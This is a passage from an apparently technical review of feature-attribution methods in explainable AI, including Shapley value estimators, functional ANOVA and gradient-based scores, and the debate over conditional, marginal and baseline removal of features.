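Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, then proved the first such guarantees for KernelSHAP itself. The number of evaluations needed to get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true scores grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes about four times as many. This number also depends on how much of $u$ an additive model fails to fit, which a user rarely knows in advance.

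Their bounds make Leverage SHAP's advantage look less general. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound for KernelSHAP's sampling is never worse than the one for Leverage SHAP's, and it is much better for some models. No sampling scheme was best in all their experiments. All these guarantees take $u$ as given, so they don't cover errors in $u$ itself, such as those from a poor estimate of conditional removal.

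Most implementations also sample in pairs: whenever they evaluate a subset, they evaluate its complement, the set of all the other features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this helps so much. Any set function is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a subset and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign:

$$u_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{u(S) + u(\bar{S})}{2}, \qquad u_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{u(S) - u(\bar{S})}{2}.$$

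The even part has no effect on the Shapley value because its marginal contributions cancel between any order of the features and the reverse of that order. If feature $i$ joins $S$ in the original order, it joins everything outside $S \cup \{i\}$ in the reversed order. For an even function, its marginal contribution is $u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)$ in the original order and $u(S) - u(S \cup \{i\})$ in the reversed order. With paired samples, the regression fits the even and odd parts separately, so errors in the even part no longer distort the scores.

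Their method, OddSHAP, fits only the odd part. It first fits decision trees to the sampled values to find which groups of features have joint effects, then runs a regression that includes those groups. On crime data with 101 features, using about 100 evaluations per feature, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.75 for Leverage SHAP and 2.7 for random orders. OddSHAP had the best average rank across eight tests, although another method, RegressionMSR, was slightly more accurate on a language model with 14 features and an image model with 16.

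RegressionMSR fits trees to the sampled values, computes the trees' Shapley values exactly, and then corrects for the trees' errors. On the crime data, RegressionMSR had an error of 0.56, while a similar estimate without the correction had an error of 5.3, which was worse than using random orders.

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for tree models without sampling. By additivity, a feature's score for an ensemble is the sum of its scores for the individual trees. Within a tree, each leaf depends only on the features along the path to it, so TreeSHAP can work through the paths instead of all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features. The result is exact, but only for TreeSHAP's own removal rule. Fumagalli and colleagues list exact algorithms for several other types of models, including linear models, Gaussian processes and some graph neural networks.

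Most selection methods use relaxed masks, which replace the yes-or-no choice for each feature with a number between 0 and 1, so that they can improve the whole selection gradually using gradients. A pixel with a value of 0.5 is half blurred, so the mask doesn't correspond to any subset of features. Searching over such masks can also turn up odd patterns that fool the model without covering anything important. Meaningful Perturbations guards against this by building masks from a coarse grid, penalizing jagged ones and shifting the image randomly during the search. The smooth outlines in its explanations therefore come partly from these safeguards, not only from the model.

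MIR uses a greedy search. It divides the image into segments and repeatedly deletes the segment whose removal lowers the correct class's score the least, until the classifier gets the image wrong. This is simple, but it can miss a smaller subset of segments that a different order of deletions would have reached.

For some models, solvers can find a subset and prove that it is minimal. Vidal and Ferry describe abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of feature values that guarantee the same prediction whatever values the other features take. For the fire alarm, the hall detector and the kitchen detector each form such a set alone, but the light doesn't, because the model's formula allows the light to be on while both detectors are quiet. Such proofs require a full mathematical description of the model, and researchers have made them practical for random forests and boosted trees. "Minimal"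 means only that no feature can be dropped from the set without losing the guarantee, and finding the smallest such set is harder.

**Learned explainers.** The fastest approach is to train a second model that outputs each explanation in a single pass. CXPlain learns from explanations computed in advance, while L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and the Masking Model train a network to choose a subset of features. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) describes training a function to fit true or estimated Shapley values.

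L2X and INVASE gain speed by training a network to select features, but they train it together with the model that makes predictions from those features, so the two can learn to encode the answer in the choice of features. The selector might reveal only the top left pixel whenever the answer is "cat" and only the bottom right pixel whenever it is "dog". The predictor could then get every answer right from the position of the visible pixel, and the explanation would highlight a pixel that has nothing to do with cats. REAL-X prevents this by training the predictor first, on randomly chosen subsets of features, so that the choice of subset carries no information about the answer.

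### Complete explanations and simple ones

Covert and colleagues argue that the Shapley value gives the most complete summary of how a model works. It counts what a feature adds alone and in every combination with other features, and it divides the whole change in the prediction among the features. Among the alternatives, removing or adding one feature at a time ignores how features interact, Banzhaf values don't add up to the whole change, and a selected subset doesn't show how much each feature matters or in which direction.

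Completeness takes a lot of computation. For a model with 20 features, removing one at a time takes 21 evaluations of $u$, whereas a Shapley estimate at the rate in Fumagalli and colleagues' tests takes about 2,000. If the removal rule averages over 512 replacement values, the Shapley estimate needs roughly a million model calls to explain one prediction. Learned explainers and TreeSHAP avoid most of this computation, but learned explainers need extra training and TreeSHAP requires a tree-based model.

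Complete explanations can also be harder to use. Covert and colleagues cite one study in which people were less likely to understand SHAP's charts than simpler explanations and found the charts more mentally demanding. They cite another in which longer explanations took more time and effort to understand and sometimes kept people from drawing the right conclusion. Psychologists have found that people are more satisfied with explanations that cite fewer causes.

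Satisfaction is weak evidence that an explanation is good, though. "The alarm sounded because the light was on" gives one cause, is easy to understand, and correctly identifies a high-value subset under conditional removal, but an engineer who believed it would inspect the wrong wire. The findings on comprehension are a stronger argument for simplicity, because a reader who misunderstands twenty scores may learn less than one who understands three.

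A method can simplify an explanation and still use Shapley values by scoring groups of features, such as regions of an image or sets of related measurements, which also reduces the number of subsets. But grouping changes the scores. The hall detector and its light have a Shapley value of 1/8 as a group and 1/6 as the sum of two separate scores, so the groups have to be chosen before the calculation and reported with the result. Showing only the largest few scores leaves the scores unchanged, but it can hide a group of correlated features whose individual scores are all small. For a loan applicant who will read only three reasons, it makes sense to group the related features first and then show the top three groups.

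## Other ways of classifying the same methods

Researchers before and after Covert and colleagues have looked for a common form for explanation methods. Some of their schemes include methods that never remove a feature. Others score pairs and larger groups of features, whereas the three-choice framework produces only either a score for each feature or a selected subset of features.

### Three earlier unifications

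In the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee described six methods, including LIME and DeepLIFT, as additive feature attribution methods. Each explains a prediction with an additive model like LIME's, and they differ only in how they compute its coefficients.

Also in 2017, Ancona and colleagues compared methods that use gradients. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) summarizes their result as showing that each method multiplies the input by a modified version of the gradient. DeepLIFT also belongs to this group, so one method can fit two quite different descriptions.

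The SHAP paper had grouped several local methods into one class, and Covert, Lundberg and Lee's 2020 paper on SAGE did the same for global methods. It defined additive importance measures, which score features so that the sum of the scores in any subset, plus a constant, approximates how well the model performs with that subset. The three-choice framework then united local scores, global scores and feature selection, and Covert and colleagues called it "perhaps the broadest unifying theory yet".

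The number of methods a framework covers is a poor guide to its breadth. Deng and colleagues count fourteen methods in their own framework and six, five and four in three earlier ones, but their comparison omits the removal-based framework, which covers 26. Those 26 include several versions of SHAP but no gradient methods.

### Splitting a prediction into effects

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest alternative to the three-choice framework. The paper, which is separate from the one on OddSHAP, starts from functional ANOVA (functional analysis of variance), a statistical technique that writes a model's output as a sum of effects, one for every subset of features.

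The effects build up from the smallest subset. The empty set's effect is the prediction with no features known. The effect of any larger subset is whatever its prediction contains beyond the effects of the smaller subsets inside it:

$$m(S) = F(x_S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} m(T).$$

The $2^d$ effects sum to the full prediction. The effect of a single feature is its main effect, and the effect of two or more features is an interaction. The same steps work for any set function $u$, and game theorists call the results Harsanyi dividends.

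Fumagalli and colleagues' example has three independent features, each with a mean of zero:

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3.$$

If we know none of the features, the average prediction is 0. If we know only $x_1$, every term containing $x_2$ or $x_3$ averages to zero, so the prediction is $x_1$, which is the main effect of feature 1. If we know $x_1$ and $x_2$, the prediction is $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, and subtracting the two main effects leaves an interaction of $x_1x_2$. In the same way, the interaction among all three features is $x_1x_2x_3$, so each term of the formula is one effect.

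This match fails when features are correlated and removal is conditional. Take the model $x_1 + x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, follow a joint normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.9. For the input (1, 1), knowing that $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_2$ to 0.9, so the prediction from $x_1$ alone is 1.9. Each main effect is 1.9, but the full prediction is only 2, so the interaction must be −1.8, even though the model's formula contains no interaction. The −1.8 corrects for counting the features' shared information twice.

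### Pure, partial and full effects

Fumagalli and colleagues turn this decomposition into four questions for someone choosing a method.

| Question | Options |
|---|---|
| What does the explanation measure? | One prediction, or a global quantity: the variance of the predictions or the loss |
| What gets a score? | Individual features, groups of features (joint effects) or interactions |
| How much should the data's distribution matter? | Baseline, marginal or conditional removal |
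| How far should interactions count? | Pure (not at all), partial or full |

The first question concerns the behavior, the third concerns removal, and the second and fourth each cover part of the choice of summary. For individual features, a pure effect is what a feature adds to the empty set, a partial effect is its Shapley value, and a full effect is what is lost when we remove it from the complete set.

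In the example, the three scores for feature 1 differ only in how they weight each effect. Effects that don't involve feature 1 get no weight. The last column uses an invented input, (1, −2, 1).

| Score for feature 1 | $x_1$ | $x_1x_2$ | $x_1x_2x_3$ | Score at (1, −2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | −2/3 |
| Full | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features involved, so feature 1 gets half of $x_1x_2$. The Banzhaf value also gives it half of $x_1x_2$, but only 1/4 of $x_1x_2x_3$ instead of 1/3. A full effect includes the whole interaction, because removing either feature eliminates it. At this input, feature 1 raises the prediction on its own and lowers it in combination with the others.

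Fumagalli and colleagues found a similar reversal in a language model trained to score the sentiment of film reviews from −1 to 1. The model gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" a score of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the baseline. The word "but" had a negative pure effect, while its partial and full effects were positive. Its interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable" were both strongly positive, which makes sense, since readers take "but" as a sign to discount the criticism before it. Someone who saw only the pure effect would conclude that "but" made the review sound worse.

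A feature can also look irrelevant when its interactions with other features are left out. In a model of Californian house prices, median income had almost no pure effect on the variance of the predictions but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions that included latitude and longitude.

Several familiar methods for individual features fit into a grid of removal rules and effects.

| | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
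|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | ArchAttribute | Partial dependence plot | M plot |
| Partial | SHAP with fixed replacements | SHAP with marginal removal | SHAP with conditional removal, SAGE |
| Full | Occlusion | Permutation test | PredDiff, conditional permutation test |

ArchAttribute adds a feature or a group of features to a baseline input. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature takes different values, and an M plot does the same with conditional averages. SAGE belongs in the conditional column only in theory, because in practice it uses marginal removal.

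### Scores for interactions

A joint effect and an interaction are different quantities, even for the same two features. In the example, the pure joint effect of features 1 and 2 is $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, everything they contribute together. Their pure interaction is only $x_1x_2$, the part that neither contributes alone. To measure an interaction when the features in $T$ are already known, we compute

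$$u(T \cup \{i,j\}) - u(T \cup \{i\}) - u(T \cup \{j\}) + u(T).$$

A pure interaction takes $T$ to be empty, a full interaction takes it to be all the other features, and a partial interaction averages over the possible choices of $T$. For features 1 and 2, the full interaction is $x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, and the Shapley interaction index, which is a partial interaction, is $x_1x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2x_3$.

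In the fire alarm example, conditional removal gives the hall detector and its light a pure interaction of $1 - 1 - 1 + 3/4 = -1/4$, although the model ignores the light. Their full interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 0$, because the kitchen detector already sets off the alarm. Anyone who reports an interaction therefore needs to specify the removal rule and the type of effect, as with a feature's score.

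Even then, opposite kinds of logic can give the same interaction value. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* compares an OR function whose inputs are both active with an AND function that has one inactive input. For the OR case, suppose either detector can trigger the alarm and both have gone off. With marginal removal, their interaction is −1/4. For the AND case, suppose the alarm needs both detectors and only the hall detector has gone off. The expected output is 1/4 if we know neither detector's state, 1/2 if we know only the hall detector's, and 0 if we know that the kitchen detector has not gone off. The interaction is again $0 - 1/2 - 0 + 1/4 = -1/4$, and the hall detector's Shapley value is 1/8 in both cases.

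The kitchen detector makes the hall detector unnecessary in the first case, while in the second the hall detector has no effect when the kitchen detector is silent. The paper distinguishes the cases by also measuring the other features' effect on their own, which is +1/4 in the first case and −1/4 in the second. It labels the hall detector "redundant" in the first case and "gated" in the second. In tests on known functions, interaction values alone never distinguished the two, whereas the labels were correct about three quarters of the time. On real data, between 45% and 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels.

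The drawback of interaction scores is that there are so many of them. Twenty features form 190 pairs, before we count larger groups. Some methods therefore score only groups up to a chosen size and spread the larger interactions over them. A maximum size of one gives Shapley values, and a maximum size of $d$ gives the full functional ANOVA decomposition.

### Gradients, paths and the limit of removal

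The simplest gradient score for a feature, gradient × input, multiplies the feature's value by the slope of the output at the input being explained. Sarpong and Commey show how this can fail with the model $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. The output rises by 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but the curve is almost flat at $x = 1$, so gradient × input there is only 0.034.

Integrated Gradients fixes this by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline $b$ to the input:

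$$a_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

Here it gives the full 0.993. This looks much like baseline removal, since the scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$. The Shapley value with fixed replacements can also be seen as an average over paths that switch features from their baseline to their actual values one at a time. The straight path changes all features at once. Halfway along it, every feature is midway between its baseline and actual values, so the input doesn't correspond to any subset of features.

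The models $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ show why this matters. We explain the input (1, 1) and use zeros as the baseline. Each model outputs 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, so their set functions are identical.

| Method | Scores for $x_1x_2$ | Scores for $x_1^2x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1/2, 1/2) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| Gradient × input | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

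The values in the last two rows differ between models that have the same set function, so no summary of that function could reproduce them. Gradient methods therefore fall outside the three-choice framework, whatever summary rule is used.

Deng and colleagues include Integrated Gradients by splitting the output more finely. They expand the model around the baseline as a Taylor series, a sum of terms built from powers of the features. A term with one feature is an independent effect, and a term with several is an interaction effect. Integrated Gradients divides each term among its features in proportion to their powers, so feature 1 gets two thirds of $x_1^2x_2$. The Shapley value ignores the powers and divides the term equally. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the terms for a subset of features add up to that subset's functional ANOVA effect under baseline removal, so the two schemes agree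 wherever they overlap. The series requires a smooth model. Many neural networks aren't smooth, so Deng and colleagues use a smooth approximation for those.

They also propose a test of fairness. Their example is a classifier whose score for "study room" is 3 if the picture contains a book, plus 2 if it also contains a desk and a lamp. A fair method must credit the book with its whole independent effect of 3 and divide exactly 2 for the interaction among the three objects and no others. The Shapley value passes, with $3\tfrac{2}{3}$ for the book and $\tfrac{2}{3}$ each for the desk and the lamp. Integrated Gradients and one version of DeepLIFT also pass. Occlusion fails because it gives the book 5 and the other two objects 2 each, a total of 9 for a score of 5. It is therefore ruled out as a way of dividing up the score, but its value of 5 for the book is how far the score would fall if the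 book were removed.

### Explanations as local approximations

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) treat an explanation as a simple model $g$ that imitates the original model $f$ near the input. The choice of neighborhood and loss specifies a method. The neighborhood determines the altered inputs on which $g$ has to match $f$, and the loss measures the mismatch.

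They fit eight methods into this form. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion switch features on and off and compare outputs. Four gradient methods alter the input continuously and compare slopes instead. SmoothGrad, for example, adds random noise $\xi$ to the input and looks for the weights $w$ that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert \nabla f(x + \xi) - w \rVert^2\bigr].$$

The best $w$ is the average gradient over the noisy inputs, which SmoothGrad computes. If the noise shrinks to zero, the result is the ordinary gradient at $x$. The eighth method, C-LIME, uses the same noise as SmoothGrad but compares outputs.

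Han and colleagues prove that no explanation is accurate in every neighborhood unless the original model $f$ is as simple as $g$. For any explanation that fits well in one neighborhood, there is another neighborhood where its worst error is at least as large as the distance between $f$ and the closest simple model. So it makes no sense to ask for the best explanation without specifying a neighborhood. But the theorem is a limited argument against any particular explanation, because the neighborhood where the explanation fails may contain only inputs that nobody cares about.

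They criticize earlier unifications, including Covert and colleagues', for their limited scope and for giving no guidance on when to prefer one method over another. Their own rule is that a method should recover the original model whenever that model is simple enough to be recovered. This is a sensible minimum, but it isn't enough to choose a method for a complex network. Their scheme also lacks detail on how features are removed, which is the most detailed part of the three-choice framework. In their table, the methods that switch features off multiply them by zero, so marginal and conditional removal are not distinguished.

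### Five choices and a reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey's survey covers local methods of all these kinds, and organizes them by five choices.

| Choice | What it settles | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | SHAP and its variants |
| Reference | What the input is compared with | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | The route from the reference to the input | Integrated Gradients and its variants |
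| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as local | LIME, occlusion, RISE |
| Conservation rule | What total is preserved while passing credit back through a network | Layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT |

The last choice adds backpropagation methods to the classification. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the model's output, divides it among the units of the previous layer, and repeats this until it reaches the input. The scores in every layer add up to the same total, but different rules divide it differently.

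The five choices are less independent than Covert and colleagues' three. A fixed reference determines what absence means, and most methods have no path or conservation rule. When Sarpong and Commey later define the space of choices formally, they include only the first four, so two backpropagation methods with different conservation rules could occupy the same point in it.

They conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these four choices. But methods that share all four can still disagree because they summarize effects differently, as RISE's average and the Banzhaf value did about the fire alarm's light.

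The survey's most practical contribution is a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Sarpong and Commey present it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. They illustrate it with a credit-risk model explained by a version of TreeSHAP that uses marginal removal.

| What to report | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Boosted trees, probability of default |
| 2. Features, grouping and display | 14 columns of the dataset |
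| 3. Baseline or reference data | 1,000 training cases |
| 4. Value function or perturbation distribution | Marginal removal |
| 5. Path or sampling strategy | TreeSHAP's exact algorithm |
| 6. Axioms satisfied or not | All the Shapley axioms |
| 7. Approximation error, samples and random seeds | Exact, so no sampling error |
| 8. Sanity checks | Scores change when the model's parameters are randomized |
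| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.012 |
| 10. Known problems | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The example doesn't fully meet its own checklist, because item 9 asks for a measure of stability as well as one of faithfulness. The first five items would still give a person with two conflicting explanations of a loan denial most of the information they need. For such cases, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing value functions and baselines, and then measuring the approximation error. Anyone comparing the methods should report a true disagreement only if all of these match.

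### One method in five schemes

All five schemes include occlusion. Covert and colleagues describe it as removing one feature at a time from the complete set. Fumagalli and colleagues classify it as a full effect with baseline removal, and Deng and colleagues as a score that includes every interaction in full. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a Shapley estimate based on a single coalition, and Han and colleagues as a linear fit to perturbations that single out one feature. These descriptions are compatible because they all refer to the same calculation.

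| Scheme | Main coverage | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Covert and colleagues | Local and global scores, feature selection | Gradients, paths, interaction scores |
| Fumagalli and colleagues | Local and global scores, interactions, some gradient methods | Feature selection, retrained models, parts of LIME |
| Sarpong and Commey | Local scores, including gradient and backpropagation methods | Most global methods, an explicit summary rule |
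| Han and colleagues | Eight local methods, four of them based on gradients | Global methods, DeepLIFT, removal rules other than zeros |
| Deng and colleagues | Fourteen local methods, most of them for neural networks | Global methods, conditional removal |

The two most similar schemes, Covert and colleagues' and Fumagalli and colleagues', represent the same information about a prediction in different forms. One can calculate all $2^d$ effects from the $2^d$ values of $u$, and recover $u$ by adding up the effects. The three-choice framework could therefore include interaction scores as new summary rules, much like *GRANITE*'s interaction operator.

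The two schemes differ more in how finely they divide the methods. Fumagalli and colleagues have three removal rules where Covert and colleagues have fourteen, so some methods fit awkwardly. For example, they classify the standard version of TreeSHAP as conditional, although its averages can differ considerably from true conditional ones. They also have no category for the loss on a single prediction, which LossSHAP explains. However, their scheme shows why "but" can score negative with one summary and positive with another, which the labels "add one" and "Shapley value" alone do not.

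The two schemes work well together for a user with a model of tabular data. The user can narrow down the kind of score with Fumagalli and colleagues' questions, then use the longer list of removal rules to help specify how to compute it. Neither scheme is enough for Integrated Gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation, whose users must also report the path or the conservation rule, respectively.

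## Whether one way of removing features is correct

Covert and colleagues argue that only conditional removal obeys the laws of probability for the data at hand. Critics object that this method gives credit to features the model never uses, such as the light in the fire alarm example.

### The argument from probability

The argument for conditional removal starts from the view that a classifier's output is a probability estimate given all the features. An output of 0.8 for a label means an estimated 80% chance that the label is right. The natural reading of $F(x_S)$ is then the estimate given only the features in $S$. A subset function gives one such estimate for every $S$, and these estimates can contradict each other.

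The fault monitor outputs 1 if exactly one of the hall detector and its light is on. Joint marginal removal gives 0 when we keep no features. When we keep only the light, it gives 0.9 if the light is on and 0.1 if it is off. These cannot all be sensible estimates of the chance of a fault. An estimate made before looking at the light has to be a weighted average of the possible estimates after looking, and any average of 0.9 and 0.1 is at least 0.1.

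Covert and colleagues rule out such contradictions with a property called consistency. A subset function $F$ is consistent with a distribution $q$ over the features if its estimates, combined with $q$, satisfy two laws:

- The probability that one of several mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities.
- The probability of $A$ given $B$ is $P(A, B)/P(B)$.

They prove that for any $q$, a model $f$ has exactly one consistent subset extension:

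$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

This is conditional removal, with $q$ as the distribution of the data. Separate proofs cover classifiers that output probabilities and regression models that output expected values.

The proof for classifiers rests on the law of total probability. To find the probability of a label $y$ from the kept features alone, we go through every value that the missing features could take:

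$$q(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar{S}}} q(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar{S}})\, q(x_{\bar{S}} \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar{S}}} f(x_S, x_{\bar{S}})\, q(x_{\bar{S}} \mid x_S).$$

The second step holds because the estimate is the model's own output when every feature is known. Fixing $f$ and $q$ therefore determines the right-hand side. The next step in the proof is to check that removing features in stages gives the same result as removing them all at once. For regression, the same argument applies to expected values.

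In the fire alarm example, suppose we keep only the light, and it is on. The alarm is certain to sound if the hall detector has gone off, and has a 1/2 chance of sounding if it hasn't. Marginal removal gives 3/4, which is the right average only if the hall detector is silent half the time that the light is on. In the data, the hall detector has always gone off when the light is on, so the consistent answer is 1.

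### The distribution behind each rule

The theorem does not determine which $q$ to use. Covert and colleagues call the true data distribution the natural choice, but several rival rules pass the same test with a different $q$.

| Removal rule | Distribution it is consistent with |
|---|---|
| Conditional | The data |
| Generator, surrogate, missingness during training, separate models | The data, if the trained models are optimal |
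| Joint marginal | The data, if the features are independent |
| Product of marginals | Each feature distributed as in the data, but all independent |
| Uniform | Each feature uniform over its range, and all independent |
| Fixed values | Every feature always at its fixed value |
| Tree paths, extended pixels | None |
| Blurring, LIME's rule for tables | Not applicable, since the removed values still affect the output |

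So consistency alone can't show that conditional removal on the real data is better than QII or occlusion. It does show what someone must believe to read QII or occlusion scores as statements about probability. For QII, they must believe that the light and the hall detector are independent.

Replacing features with fixed baseline values is a limiting case of conditional removal. A limit is needed because if every feature always sits at its baseline, the actual input has no chance of occurring, and we can't condition on an impossible event. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) instead use a distribution in which each feature independently takes its actual value with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and its baseline value otherwise. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, conditional removal under this distribution approaches baseline removal. With $\varepsilon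 = 0.01$ and a baseline of zeros, the fire alarm's prediction with nothing known is $1 - 0.99^2 \approx 0.02$, close to the 0 that baseline removal gives. Replacing features with zeros therefore amounts to assuming that the detectors almost never go off, though in the example each goes off half the time.

TreeSHAP's own removal rule matches no single distribution, because its branch shares reflect only the splits higher up the tree. If a tree splits on age and then on retirement, TreeSHAP treats the two as related when we remove retirement but as unrelated when we remove age. The problem affects fewer users than it once did, because recent TreeSHAP releases use marginal removal by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

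### From conditional removal to the mean in two assumptions

Covert and colleagues also show how the cheaper rules approximate conditional removal:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})] \;\approx\; f(x_S, \mathbb{E}[X_{\bar{S}}]).$$

The first step assumes the features are independent, which turns conditional removal into marginal removal. The second also assumes the model is linear, which turns marginal removal into replacement by the mean. They admit that the two assumptions rarely hold together, especially for the complex models that people most want to explain. They still think these steps partly justify methods that use default values. That justification is weak for zeros, which equal the mean only when the data are centered.

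Fumagalli and colleagues give more exact conditions under which marginal removal equals replacement by the mean. The two are equal for a linear model, even when the features are correlated. If the features are independent, the model can also contain products of different features, as long as no feature is raised to a power.

The fire alarm fits this description if we write it as $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. Setting both detectors to their average of 1/2 gives $1/2 + 1/2 - 1/4 = 3/4$, the same value as marginal removal. But an engineer could also have programmed the alarm as the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$. This formula gives the same output as the first whenever each detector is either on or off, but it gives 1/2 at the averages. The result of replacing features with their means therefore depends on how the model handles a half-active detector, an input that never occurs.

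### Support from psychology

Covert and colleagues also look for a psychological reason to prefer one rule. According to Kahneman and Miller's norm theory (1986), people judge whether an outcome is normal by comparing it with similar cases they remember or imagine. They hold some features fixed and let others vary. Someone who wonders whether a loan refusal was normal might think of other applicants with the same income but different jobs. This resembles keeping some features and averaging over the rest.

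"Explaining by Removing" applies the downhill rule, a finding by Kahneman and Tversky, to the choice of distribution. When people imagine how a bad event could have gone differently, they tend to change a surprising detail or otherwise make the story more coherent. If a driver crashes after taking an unusual route, people are more likely to imagine the usual route than an even stranger one. Conditional removal similarly gives more weight to values that fit the features that were kept.

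This support is modest. Norm theory also fits marginal removal, which averages over alternatives too, and Covert and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't specify a distribution. The downhill rule describes a bias in how people assign blame, which makes it a poor standard for explaining what a model does. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, analysts rated the version of Shapley values that draws every absent feature independently as the clearest, although it produces even more unrealistic combinations than joint marginal removal. Clear explanations may still be wrong, but the rating is some evidence against the idea that people naturally expect replacement values to be plausible.

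### The argument from intervention

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reject conditional removal. They distinguish between a feature of the world and the value entered into the algorithm. For example, we can enter "on" as the input for a light without touching the light. They argue that to find out what an input does, we should set it directly and leave the other inputs unchanged.

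Causal inference has a notation for this. Writing $do(X_S = x_S)$ means that someone sets the features in $S$ to these values, instead of merely observing them. If we set the inputs in $S$ and draw the rest from their usual distribution, the average output is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})],$$

which is joint marginal removal. Observing that the light is on tells us about the hall detector, but typing "on" doesn't. The only causal knowledge this requires is that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, so nobody needs to know what causes what in the building. The removed inputs also keep their natural links to each other, which is why the argument favors the joint marginal over the product of marginals.

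Intervention also resolves the fault monitor's apparent contradiction. The numbers 0, 0.1 and 0.9 are then average outputs from experiments on the inputs, rather than beliefs held before and after seeing the light. Forcing the light's input can easily produce mismatches that never occur naturally.

Their main objection to conditional removal is based on an example much like that of the light. Conditional removal gives half the credit to an unused copy of the only feature the model uses, while marginal removal gives the copy none.

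They then tested both rules on linear models, taking the correct score for feature $j$ to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Marginal removal came closer to this score on both simulated data and smartphone recordings of human activity. But this score is what marginal removal computes for a linear model, so the experiments measure how much the two rules differ and can't show which is right.

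The word "intervention" can also be misread. *FADO* (2026) points out that the argument concerns a causal graph in which no feature affects any other. Even if age affects income in the real world, changing the age input leaves the income input unchanged. A marginal score therefore describes the effect of editing a record, which can differ from the effect of changing the person's situation.

### The argument for a baseline

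Sundararajan and Najmi also raise the objection about unused features. They restate the dummy property for the model $f$ instead of the set function $u$, so that a feature that never changes the model's output should score zero. Conditional removal violates this version of the property. They warn that an auditor who has required a model to ignore a feature could wrongly conclude from the scores that the model uses it.

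In one experiment, researchers applied conditional removal to records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features. The linear model used only three features, yet the other seven also got credit. When the researchers added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical scores. This happened because they computed the conditional averages from exact matches, and after the noise no two patients shared any value. The first feature in any order therefore identified the patient completely and got all the credit, so averaging over the orders gave each feature a tenth. Matching on similar values instead reduces the problem, but the researchers found no clear way to decide how similar the values should be. The identical scores are an objection to estimating conditional removal from exact matches, but the unused features would still get credit with a perfect estimate.

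Another of their objections is weaker than it looks, because it compares scores computed with different lists of features. They report that conditional scores for the sum of two models can differ from the sum of the scores for each. In their example, $f_1 = y^2$ and $f_2 = x$, and the input is $x = y = 5$. They explain $f_1$ with $y$ alone and get 22.5 for $y$, while in the combined model $y$ gets only 13.25. If we explain both $f_1$ and $f_2$ with both features, $y$ gets 11.25 from $f_1$ and 2 from $f_2$, which add up to the 13.25 it gets in the combined model.

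"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" proposes the Shapley value with a fixed baseline and proves that it is the only method that satisfies a list of axioms, all stated for the model function $f$ itself. For instance, switching a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit must not change its score, and if a model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. The theorem takes the baseline as given, so it doesn't show which baseline to choose.

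They see the choice of baseline as useful flexibility. When explaining a loan refusal, for example, the baseline's age can be set to the applicant's own. Age then scores zero, so that credit goes only to things the applicant could change. If no baseline stands out, they suggest averaging over many, which is marginal removal.

Averaging brings back a smaller problem, and the two groups of critics disagree about it. Suppose a model adds two independent features that can each be 1 or 2, and both are 2. If 2 is rarer for the first feature, that feature gets a higher score, even though the model uses both in the same way. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues think it is sensible, because the rarer value explains more of the difference between the output and its average.

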